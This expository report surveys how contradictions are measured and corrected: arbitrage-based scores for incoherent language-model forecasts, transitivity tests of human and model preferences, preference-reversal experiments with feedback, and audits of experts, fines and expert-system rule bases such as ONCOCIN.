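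Paleka and colleagues object that scores like these are hard to compare across relations, and that the negation gap is the same for answers of 0.5 and 0.6 as for 0.89 and 0.01. They propose scoring every relation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster.

If a bookmaker's prices were fixed, such a trader could repeat the same bets forever and the bookmaker's losses would have no limit. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from *p* to *r* gains ln(*r*/*p*) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) dollars if it is false, where ln is the natural logarithm and a negative gain is a loss.

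If the magistrate assigns a probability of 0.6 to the defendant appearing and 0.6 to the defendant failing to appear, the trader moves both prices to 0.5. If the defendant appears, the trader loses 0.182 on the claim about appearing, since ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182, and gains 0.223 on the claim about failing to appear, since ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223, for a profit of 0.041. If the defendant fails to appear, the loss and gain switch claims, and the profit is the same.

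For any probability *p* of a claim and *q* of its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

When the answers are coherent, *q* equals 1 − *p*, the square roots add up to 1, and the score is 0. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the roots are √0.20 and √0.30, which add up to 0.9949, and the score is about 0.010. For 0.6 and 0.6, they add up to 0.9798, and the score is about 0.041. Doubling the answers' excess over 100% from 10 percentage points to 20 roughly quadruples the score.

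Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the score reaches 0.01, which corresponds to giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. A forecaster who always says 50% fails the conditional probability check with a score of 0.069.

Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and limit the size of the bets instead. Their score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee when the payouts of all tickets bought and sold add up to no more than $1. They compute it with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best choice within a set of limits.

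In their worked example, a language model forecasts a stock's return, measured in standard deviations. It gives a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for 26.11 cents in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.22 cents. If the return lands in the wide range, the trader collects 33 cents on one narrow ticket and pays out 33 cents on the wide one. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. The trader keeps about 1.1 cents either way, so the score is about 0.011.

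The same number can be defined without a trader, as the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a change is the largest amount any one forecast moves. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by 0.011 makes them add up.

The table compares the scores for negation.

| Chance of appearing, chance of failing to appear | Gap between total and 1 | Moving-price score | Limited-stake score |
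|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.10 |
| 0.89, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.05 |

Only the moving-price score distinguishes the top row from the bottom one. In the bottom row, the magistrate says there is a 1% chance that the defendant will stay away, but the other answer implies 11%. Anyone who cares about rare events will want a score that penalises such a gap heavily.

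The limited-stake score covers a whole set of answers at once. Suppose a magistrate gives a 40% chance each to a defendant arriving on time, arriving late and not arriving. Any two of these add up to 80%, which is possible, but all three add up to 120%. A tester who checked only pairs would miss the problem, while the limited-stake score is 0.067. Andrews sees this coverage as the main attraction of if-and-only-if results such as the Dutch book theorem with its converse. If a set of answers passes, no further test of the same answers can find incoherence.

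As before, large sets can take too long to check. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions, for example, have more than a billion possible combinations of outcomes. Scores from different question sets are also hard to compare, because adding a question can raise the score but never lower it.

Rounding can create small violations too. If a coherent forecaster rounds to four decimal places, as Andrews and Sarkar instructed their models to do, each answer moves by at most 0.00005, so the limited-stake score cannot exceed that. A coherent forecaster who rounds to whole percentages could score up to 0.005.

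### Telling cycles from noise

A question like "Whom would you rather release?" may have no true answer. So a violation in someone's preferences shows that no single ranking fits their choices, but not necessarily that one of the choices was wrong.

The simplest test asks someone to choose between each pair of three options and looks for a cycle. Since people and language models often choose differently on different occasions, researchers usually work with the probability of each choice. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, compare three standards:

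- The weak standard requires a ranking in which the higher option of each pair wins at least half the time.
- The high-certainty standard requires the higher option to win at least 90% of the time.
- The mixture standard allows the chooser to hold several rankings and draw one at random for each choice, provided that every ranking is transitive.

With up to five options, choices meet the mixture standard exactly when every three options satisfy the triangle inequality: Pr(A over B) + Pr(B over C) − Pr(A over C) ≤ 1. Larger sets must also meet other conditions. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the inequality to people who chose up to 15 times between each pair from a set of five items. As the title indicates, choices can vary a lot and still fit a mixture of consistent rankings.

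*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. A chooser should meet this condition if it gives each option a fixed score, adds random noise of the same kind to every score, and picks the option with the higher result. The score gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the other two gaps, so noise should reverse that choice least often.

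The table applies these conditions to five choosers. The first two are the magistrates from the earlier three-cue example, where A, B and C are Adams, Brown and Clark.

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak standard | Mixture standard | Strong stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the cues every time | 1 | 1 | 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Uses a random cue each time | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
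| Is sure about two pairs, guesses on the third | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Has a ranking, but uneven noise | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Has a ranking and even noise | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A failure of strong stochastic transitivity rules out a single ranking blurred by even noise, but it does not prove a cycle. The chooser with uneven noise fails by 0.2, because A beats C 60% of the time instead of at least 80%, yet A still beats B, B beats C and A beats C more often than not. If A instead beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C only 40%, the choices also fail by 0.2, but they do form a cycle. According to a review cited in *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, researchers have found plenty of violations of the strong standard in people but little evidence of violations of the weak one. A tester who wants to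 claim a cycle should therefore check the weak standard as well, and one who wants to claim that even a mixture of rankings can't explain the choices should check the mixture standard.

Small samples also produce violations by chance. Chawla and colleagues average the shortfalls over many groups of three options, then simulate a chooser with one noisy ranking to see how large the average gets by chance. They repeat the comparison with the wording and order of the options held fixed, because order alone can create a cycle. Someone who always picks the option named first will choose A over B, B over C and C over A if the tester lists the pairs that way. Asking each question in both orders reveals this habit. In this report's terms, the fault is instability, because the same question gets different answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) is stricter and counts such choices as incoherent whatever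 their cause.

Averaging over different questions can hide cycles. Suppose a magistrate's preferences form one cycle for theft cases and the reverse cycle for assault cases. Averaging the two brings every comparison to 50%, so the choices pass both the weak standard and the mixture standard. When Wasson and colleagues averaged across sets of moral dilemmas, four of their five language models looked transitive, though none had been transitive on every set.

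### Choices from a budget

Economists test preferences with shopping decisions, which carry more information than a choice between two options. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend each day. On Monday apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves.

On Monday, Tuesday's basket would have cost $8. The shopper could have bought it and had $2 left for more food, so choosing Monday's basket suggests that they like it better. But on Tuesday, Monday's basket would also have cost $8, so choosing Tuesday's basket suggests the opposite. If the shopper prefers more food to less, no stable set of preferences fits both choices.

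The general condition, called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, covers chains of purchases of any length. If a chain shows that someone likes basket X at least as much as basket Y, they must never have bought Y when X would have cost less than they spent. Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies this condition if and only if the purchases maximise some "well-behaved" utility function, which, among other things, rises with the amount of each good.

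Afriat also proposed an efficiency index to measure the size of a violation. The tester counts one basket as preferred to another only if the rejected basket would have cost no more than some fraction of the budget. The tester then lowers the fraction until the contradiction disappears. The shopper's contradiction disappears once the fraction falls below 80%, so the index is 0.8. An index of 1 usually means there is no violation. Andrews notes an exception when a rejected basket would have cost exactly the whole budget, and shows that drawing prices at random avoids it.

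*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applies this test to a language model. A high score means little if the budgets make violations unlikely. For example, if only income changes and prices stay the same, a shopper who spends everything cannot violate the condition. Andrews therefore suggests testing language models with more goods and many more budgets than researchers can give people.

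Someone could have coherent beliefs and consistent preferences and still ignore the beliefs when choosing. Andrews proposes testing for this with a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito about people who buy tickets that pay out in different circumstances. For example, if a buyer with the same beliefs and tastes on both days takes more rain tickets and fewer sunshine tickets on Monday than on Tuesday, rain tickets cannot have been more expensive relative to sunshine tickets on Monday. The theorem's full condition holds if and only if every purchase can be explained by one set of probabilities and one utility function in which each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last. The standard is demanding, and a person who dislikes unknown risks more than known ones may fail it for reasons many people would think sensible.

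### False alarms

A violation reveals a fault only if the questions are related as the tester assumed. Reversing a route is a fair check when all the roads are two-way, but if some are one-way, a correct program may return different distances.

Subtle differences in wording can also make a check invalid. One paraphrase pair in Fluri and colleagues is about whether the Cavendish banana's share of exports will fall below half, but one version says "by 2035" and the other "before 2035". A forecaster who takes "by 2035" to include that year could give the two versions different probabilities without being inconsistent. The researchers removed faulty paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some.

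Such errors can be common. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that three researchers checked 967 apparent violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common source of false alarms was a flawed change to the original question. Others arose because a question had several right answers. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity". *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of the same project, gives an average failure rate of 18% across about 560,000 tests. If 62% of those failures were real, the true rate would be about 11%.

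As the systems under test become more consistent, faulty links between questions account for a larger share of the apparent violations. Suppose that 1% of question pairs have a faulty link, and that every such pair produces an apparent violation. If a system contradicts itself on 10% of the sound pairs, about one in eleven apparent violations is false, but if it contradicts itself on only 0.1% of them, about ten in eleven are false.

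Loosening a relation reduces false alarms but lets real faults through, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) discusses. Suppose a tester requires the two main parties' chances of winning an election to add up to exactly 100%. A forecaster who reserves 2% for an independent candidate will fail. If the tester requires only that the total not exceed 100%, a forecaster who gives each party 30% will pass. If no one else can win, the tester can solve this problem by also asking about the independent and requiring the three chances to add up to 100%. The survey also recommends that experts review each relation before it is used, and that testers compare it with known constraints on the subject.

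Some relations rest on a judgment about the subject instead of on logic. Fluri and colleagues also tested a language model on bail decisions by making defendants' criminal records worse and checking whether the model then switched from refusing bail to granting it. Most people would call that switch a contradiction, but a magistrate who cares only about whether defendants turn up might see a longer record as evidence that a defendant has attended court before. A tester who counts such decisions as inconsistent is relying on a view about what bail is for.

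## Experiments on people with and without feedback

An experimenter can test whether feedback removes a contradiction by getting people to contradict themselves, giving them feedback and checking whether they still do it. Psychologists and economists have mostly used small gambles, where they can state the odds exactly and pay winners immediately. But wavering can also make people seem to contradict themselves, so the experimenter has to rule that out first.

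### Whether people's preferences run in circles

A sensible rule can produce cyclic preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) imagines an employer who cares more about applicants' intelligence than their experience, but knows that intelligence tests are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Suppose Davis scores 120 and has six years' experience, Evans scores 123 and has four, and Ford scores 126 and has two. The employer prefers Davis to Evans and Evans to Ford, because each pair's scores differ by only 3 points, but prefers Ford to Davis, because their scores differ by 6.

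Tversky designed five gambles to reveal this kind of rule. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each step down the list added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He showed the chances as slices of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. He expected people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other on the list, and the better odds when they were far apart.

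Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. Six of the eight broke the weak standard, because no ranking fitted their majority choices. One student chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 one 70% of the time, and the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 one 60% of the time, but chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain their own preferences were transitive.

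Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that these choices may not reveal any cyclic preferences. Like the magistrate who uses a random cue each time, a student could have a consistent ranking at every moment but change it between choices, and this could produce the same majorities. The researchers therefore applied the mixture standard instead. The choices of the student above exceed the triangle inequality's limit of 1, because 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, a student whose underlying choice probabilities meet the standard could produce choices that miss it by this much about a third of the time, taking all five gambles together.

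Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one did so by clearly more than chance would explain, and another was borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested 18 unscreened students on three sets of gambles, one of which was Tversky's with the prizes raised to 2007 values. Each student again made 20 choices per pair. Two of the 54 tests failed, both for the same student. With a 5% false-alarm rate, two or three tests would fail even if every student met the standard.

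But the mixture standard can miss real cycles when opposite cycles cancel out, as they did for the magistrate with theft and assault cases. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mix of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, also objects to their approach, which assumes that people draw a preference at random for each choice.

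Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have been inconclusive. *Risky decision making* lists three that did not reproduce his pattern, including one that Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) describe in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor review six replications and find that many participants break the weak standard in ways that a version of Tversky's model predicts. Both findings can be true because a person can break the weak standard without having a cyclic preference. If few people have cyclic preferences, cycles are a poor test of whether feedback removes contradictions.

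### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Another contradiction is much easier to produce. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked students to choose between pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

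Both bets pay about $3.95 on average. Later, the students priced each bet separately. Many who had chosen the safe bet gave the long shot a higher price, which psychologists call a preference reversal. The table shows how often this happened in three experiments, and how often people did the opposite, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher.

| Participants | Price requested | Were the bets real? | Usual reversal, as a share of safe choices | Opposite reversal, as a share of long-shot choices |
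|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | No | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | No | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Yes | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness could explain the results by modelling people who had one true favourite in each pair but sometimes made mistakes when choosing or pricing. No error rates fitted the data, and the closest fit would have made the two kinds of reversal equally common overall. In the largest experiment, however, 42.5% of all answers were reversals of the usual kind and only 3.1% were of the opposite kind, so instability alone does not explain the results.

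The students seem to have used different rules for the two tasks. They set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not far enough, and they had no such starting point when choosing between bets. Across the 49 pairs in the second experiment, people chose the safe bet more often when the long shot carried a larger loss, but the size of the loss had no such effect on their prices. A larger prize on the long shot raised its price relative to the safe bet's but did not affect choices. Each rule may be adequate for its own task, and the contradiction appears only when someone applies both to the same bets.

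Reversals involving buying prices are weaker evidence of a contradiction than those involving selling prices. Someone who pays for a bet is poorer while playing it, which can change how much they value each outcome, so expected utility theory allows some reversals with buying prices. It allows none with selling prices, yet people made more of the usual reversals when they gave selling prices.

### Care, persuasion and losing money

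The experiment with 14 students tested whether care and real money would remove reversals. Each student made every choice three times. Before the final round, the experimenter told them their earlier choices and invited them to reconsider. They then learned why it was in their interest to state their true selling price, and did practice trials. Even so, 11 of the 14 made at least one usual reversal.

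The experimenter then interviewed these 11 students, explained the contradiction and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion. Three changed theirs only after the experimenter described how someone could use their answers as a money pump. The other two kept their answers and insisted they reflected their true feelings. The interviews show many people will correct a contradiction once they see it, but the experimenter pushed harder whenever a student resisted, and some may have changed their answers just to end the conversation.

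Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments to discredit the psychologists' finding as it applied to economics, but the reversals persisted. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran participants through an actual money pump until their reversals stopped.

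Losing money can therefore remove this contradiction without leading people to a better valuation. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet, but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $8. An experimenter sells them the long shot for $8, lets them swap it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $4, making $4 each time. The person could stop the losses by cutting their price for the long shot to $4. Raising their price for the safe bet to $8 would be just as consistent, but they would then be willing to pay $8 for a bet that returns less than $4 on average.

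Either change could also leave the underlying rule intact. The person may still start from the biggest prize when pricing an unfamiliar bet, and contradict themselves again. To find out whether the correction carries over, an experimenter has to run the money pump on some bets and then test the same people on different bets.

### What repeated markets teach

Ordinary markets let people trade repeatedly and see the results, though they rarely work like a money pump. Some economists think people have consistent preferences and discover them through practice. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) contrast this view with a "shaping" hypothesis, under which people adjust their preferences to the prices they see.

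Their experiment concerned the gap between the prices at which people would buy and sell the same thing. Suppose someone would pay $3 for a mug but would demand $7 to sell it. After several rounds in which mugs trade at $5, they might give $5 as both their buying and selling price. They could have worked out what the mug is worth to them or just copied the market price.

One way to distinguish these explanations is to show people different prices for the same thing. In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) manipulated the prices participants expected and studied markets whose prices had drifted apart. Both changed how people valued the goods. If the market had only helped people discover what they already preferred, the prices they saw should not have systematically affected their valuations.

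Evidence on whether markets remove preference reversals is mixed. *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2009) reports an experiment in which the gap between buying and selling prices shrank in repeated markets, but preference reversals did not decline.

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, got a different result from repeated auctions. Moderate experience eliminated the usual reversals. With more experience, people began to make the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher. An experimenter who stopped early would have concluded that the market had made people consistent.

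Braga and colleagues found little sign that bidders moved towards earlier prices, but strong evidence that they lowered their bids after a bad result. This habit could explain both stages. The long shot in the earlier example loses two times out of three, so someone who lowers their bid after each loss will lower it often. At first this corrects an inflated price, but the bidder may keep lowering the bid after the price has become reasonable. If they knew the odds from the start, they learn nothing new from a loss about what the bet is worth, so responding to this feedback isn't validation.

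Feedback could also remove the systematic contradiction but leave people's answers unstable. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* considers a pattern in which the two kinds of reversal are about equally common after repetition and feedback. The remaining reversals could then come from people wavering between the bets.

Preference reversals can weaken without feedback. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, described gambles to people as being played once, 10 times or 100 times. The usual reversals appeared for single plays and were weaker for repeated plays. Thinking about many plays may draw attention to the average payoff. An experiment that gives people both practice and feedback therefore needs a comparison group that gets the same practice without feedback, so that the effects of the two can be separated.

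### Values that are orderly but arbitrary

People can also value things consistently without a good basis for the values. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments on how people value familiar products and simple experiences. Arbitrary numbers, some taken from participants' social security numbers, strongly influenced their first valuations, but their later valuations responded sensibly to differences in quality or quantity.

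In an invented example, one shopper sees the number 12 and values an ordinary bottle of wine at $10 and a better bottle at $15. Another sees 78 and values the same bottles at $30 and $45. Both value the better bottle 50% more highly than the ordinary one, so a tester who checked each shopper's answers separately would find no contradiction.

The tester could find the problem by randomly assigning high or low numbers to many shoppers and comparing the prices they offer for the wine. The numbers are unrelated to the wine, so both groups should offer about the same price on average. If the group with high numbers consistently offers more, the numbers are affecting how much the shoppers value the wine. This test compares different people, whereas most consistency checks compare one person's answers with each other.

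Ariely and colleagues found that experience with a product did not reduce the effect, and that market forces did not necessarily reduce it either. People can learn from experience how much they enjoy a wine, but they may not learn how many dollars that enjoyment is worth. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same team, points out that if people don't reliably know what they like, we can't assume that voluntary trades make them better off.

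These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that untested values must end up contradicting each other. If people base each new valuation on their earlier ones, their valuations can stay consistently ordered even though the first was arbitrary. Contradictions are more likely when people use separate methods to produce related answers, as they did when choosing between bets and pricing them.

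### What small gambles leave open

The rate of contradictions in these experiments is a poor guide to the rate in everyday life, because researchers designed the gambles to produce contradictions. In a single session with 36 other students, Tversky compared his original gambles with two variants. Thirteen showed the predicted pattern with the original gambles, six when he doubled the gaps between the probabilities, and eight when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes from 25 cents to 10. Different gambles could make people look much more or much less consistent.

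Experiments also make people compare options they might otherwise never compare. Tversky describes someone who plans to buy a basic car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, and each seems worth the small extra charge. The buyer ends up with a car that costs $2,593, but would rather have the basic model than spend $504 on accessories. Most buyers never compare the two cars, so they don't discover the conflict.

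Laboratory feedback is also unusually fast and complete. A gambler knows the odds and may see the result within minutes. A magistrate may wait months to learn whether a defendant appeared, and never learns whether those held in jail would have. Delayed and partial feedback might do even less to make people consistent, since clear feedback often fails to do so in the laboratory. On the other hand, people who use a rule for years have many more chances to notice a conflict, and colleagues may point it out.

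These experiments mostly concern preferences, which may have no correct answer. Feedback then means losing money or seeing a price, instead of learning that a belief was false. The results therefore don't show whether correcting people's factual errors makes their beliefs more consistent. The experiments also involve only a few rules at a time, so they can't show whether contradictions accumulate as people learn more rules.

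The stakes were small too. The most anyone could win in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment with real bets was $8. Larger stakes might make people think harder, but someone who has built a career on a rule may also be more reluctant to give it up. Two of the 11 students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed refused to change answers they had given earlier in the same session.

A more direct test would be to randomly assign trainees in a profession to receive feedback or not, then look for contradictions in their judgments over several years. This would be hard to justify for magistrates or doctors, since the lack of feedback would harm the people they judge or treat.

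## Audits of experts, institutions and written rule books

Experiments with small gambles provide little evidence about rules that professionals use for years. Researchers usually study those rules through audits, which involve collecting existing judgments or written rules and looking for inconsistencies. They mostly find instability in individual experts, but they find clearer contradictions in institutions and rule books, because different people often write different parts.

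### Experts who get little feedback

Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition depends on reliable cues and enough opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but emerges only under certain conditions.

The same person can meet these conditions for one task and not for another. Kahneman and Klein's example is auditors, who may be good at judging hard data such as unpaid customer bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An auditor who is equally confident about both may be using a rule outside the setting where they learned it.

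Insurance underwriters get poor feedback on the premiums they set. If they quote too much, the customer goes elsewhere and they never learn what the risk would have cost, and if they quote too little, they may not find out for years. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an audit in which underwriters at one company priced the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10% of their average. The median difference was 55%, as when one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another $16,700.

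In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) asked seven experienced software professionals over three months to estimate how much work 60 tasks would take. Six of the tasks came up twice, and a person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average.

Neither audit shows that anyone held contradictory rules. The underwriters disagreed with one another, but each could have been applying a single consistent rule. The software professionals disagreed with their own earlier estimates, which is instability. The audits also don't show that poor feedback caused these disagreements, because neither compared these experts with similar ones who got better feedback.

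Moral philosophers are an extreme case, since no outcome can show that they judged a hypothetical dilemma wrongly. But they look for contradictions in each other's arguments, which might make them more consistent than other people. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested this by giving professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same dilemmas in different orders. In one dilemma, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. In another, they can do so by pushing one person into its path. The order affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts.

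The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side-effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, found order effects again, and also found that philosophers' choices depended on whether a policy was described in terms of the lives it would save or the lives it would lose. Neither time to reflect nor self-reported expertise on the topic reduced these effects.

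An order effect makes judgments unstable but not necessarily inconsistent. A philosopher who adjusts a principle to fit the cases they have just judged might end up with a consistent set of views, and might have reached a different consistent set if they had judged the cases in reverse order. The shoppers who based their wine prices on an arbitrary number were in a similar position. A framing effect is closer to a contradiction, because someone who accepts a policy under one description and rejects it under an equivalent one fails a paraphrase check.

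### Penalties for different kinds of wrong

An institution's rules are all in force at the same time, so an auditor can compare them without allowing for changes in policy over time. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, ask whether legal judgments that each seem sensible alone still seem sensible together. The judgments fail this test if people who see two of them together want to change one.

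Sunstein and colleagues argue that people judge a case by comparing it with others in the same category. A business fraud that is shocking compared with other business frauds makes people very angry, even if they would think it less serious than an ordinary case of physical injury. People largely agree on how to rank cases within a category. In an experiment on punitive damages, which are payments meant to punish a defendant, people's judgments shifted when they had to compare a case with one that involved another kind of harm.

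American courts encourage this narrow view. Juries typically assess one case at a time, and lawyers are not allowed to tell them what other juries have awarded.

It is also hard to turn a moral judgment into a number of dollars or years in prison. Two juries may agree on how badly a company behaved but choose very different sums, because their shared moral views don't include a rule for converting outrage into dollars.

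Fines for breaking US regulations show both problems. Within one field, such as workplace safety, worse violations carry higher fines. But Sunstein and colleagues found that the fines make little sense when compared across fields. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman notes that the maximum fine for a serious violation of worker-safety rules was $7,000, while a violation of the Wild Bird Conservation Act could cost up to $25,000.

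The fines resemble the arbitrary but orderly wine prices, except that one government is responsible for all of them. When each part of the government picks its own arbitrary starting point, its fines can be inconsistent with those set by other parts.

Whether the two fines really contradict each other depends on what fines are for. Consider three claims:

- Worse offences should carry higher maximum fines.
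- A serious safety violation is worse than a violation of the bird law.
- The bird law should carry the higher maximum fine.

Any two of these claims are compatible, but all three together are not. An economist might reject the first claim and set fines to deter offences, which can require higher fines for offences that are harder to detect. Suppose a safety violation does $7,000 of harm and inspectors always catch it, while a bird violation does $5,000 of harm and inspectors catch one in five. Fines of $7,000 and $25,000 would then make offenders pay, on average, for exactly the harm they do. Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge that this approach conflicts with ordinary moral intuitions, which focus on what the offender deserves.

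They expect large discrepancies to last indefinitely unless someone makes a special effort to remove them. They suggest "coherence commissions" to compare penalties across fields. They also think judges might do better than juries, because judges see more cases.

This explanation depends more on agencies setting their fines in isolation than on their failing to validate them. An agency could measure exactly how well its fines deter offences without ever comparing them with another agency's. If all the agencies validated their fines against the same standard, many of the discrepancies would probably disappear, but the agencies would first have to agree on that standard.

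### A table that exposes conflicting rules

Counting contradictions requires rules precise enough to compare. Expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s, are programs that reason from if-then rules supplied by human specialists. One of them, ONCOCIN, advised doctors at a Stanford cancer clinic on treating patients in experimental programmes. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a program that checked its rules for four problems:

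- Conflict: two rules apply to the same situation and give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply to the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other already covers every case it covers.
- Missing rules: a situation needs an answer and no rule supplies one.

The checker first groups the rules that determine the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one drug combination. It then finds every condition in these rules, lists all combinations of those conditions, and looks up which rules apply to each.

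The table shows the checker's results for seven rules about the dose of the drug Cytoxan. Three conditions with two values each make eight combinations.

| Blood counts | Treatment cycle | First cycle after radiation? | Rules that decide the dose | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | Yes | 80 | None |
| Low | First | Yes | 667 and 67, same dose | Redundancy |
| Normal | First | No | 76 | None |
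| Low | First | No | None | Missing rule |
| Normal | Later | Yes | 82 | None |
| Low | Later | Yes | 600 and 69, different doses | Conflict |
| Normal | Later | No | 76 | None |
| Low | Later | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 76 covers all four rows with normal blood counts, but the system uses it only when no other rule applies, so it doesn't conflict with rules 80 and 82.

Rules 600 and 69 do conflict. Suppose a patient's last dose was 240 milligrams per square metre of body surface, and their low blood counts call for a cut to 75% of the usual amount. Rule 600 does not account for the blood counts and gives 240, while Rule 69 gives 180.

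A doctor using ONCOCIN might never notice this conflict. The system stops at the first rule that succeeds, so it would recommend the same dose each time the doctor asked. The order in which it tried the rules would determine how much of a toxic drug the patient received. An auditor can find this kind of conflict by reading the rules, even when the system's answers are stable.

*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the same article, reports that when the developers ran the checker while building ONCOCIN, they found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. They also found conflicts and redundancies, generally because a rule had the wrong context and so appeared in the wrong table. The conflicts therefore came mainly from errors in recording the rules, rather than from contradictory lessons that the specialist had learned from patients.

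The checker still needed a specialist to review its results. It assumed that every combination of conditions needs a rule, but some combinations are impossible, such as a pregnant man. The tables also grow quickly. Ten conditions with four possible values each make more than a million combinations, so the method works only if the rules divide into small groups.

### Larger rule bases

Checking rules only against others in the same small group misses some contradictions. For example, suppose a university's rules say that all teaching assistants are staff, and that teaching assistants who enrol in a course are students. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* points out that these rules conflict if nobody can be both staff and a student. A checker can find the conflict only if someone gives it that restriction.

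Other conflicts appear only when one rule's conclusion triggers another rule. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, explain that the ONCOCIN checker could not follow such chains. Later tools could, but they needed a lot of computation. KB-Reducer, for example, took 10 hours of computing time to check 570 rules and generated 35,000 combinations of inputs.

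Another tool, COVER, searched for redundancy, conflict, missing rules and circular reasoning. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* reports COVER's results for four systems in real use. The table combines the counts for the four kinds of problem.

| System | Purpose | Rules or equivalent items | Problems found | Problems per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
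| MMU FDIR | Diagnosing and repairing faults, for NASA and Lockheed | 170 | 10 | 5.9 |
| TAPES | Recommending adhesive tapes | 230 | 25 | 10.9 |
| DISPLAN | Planning health care | 405 | 66 | 16.3 |
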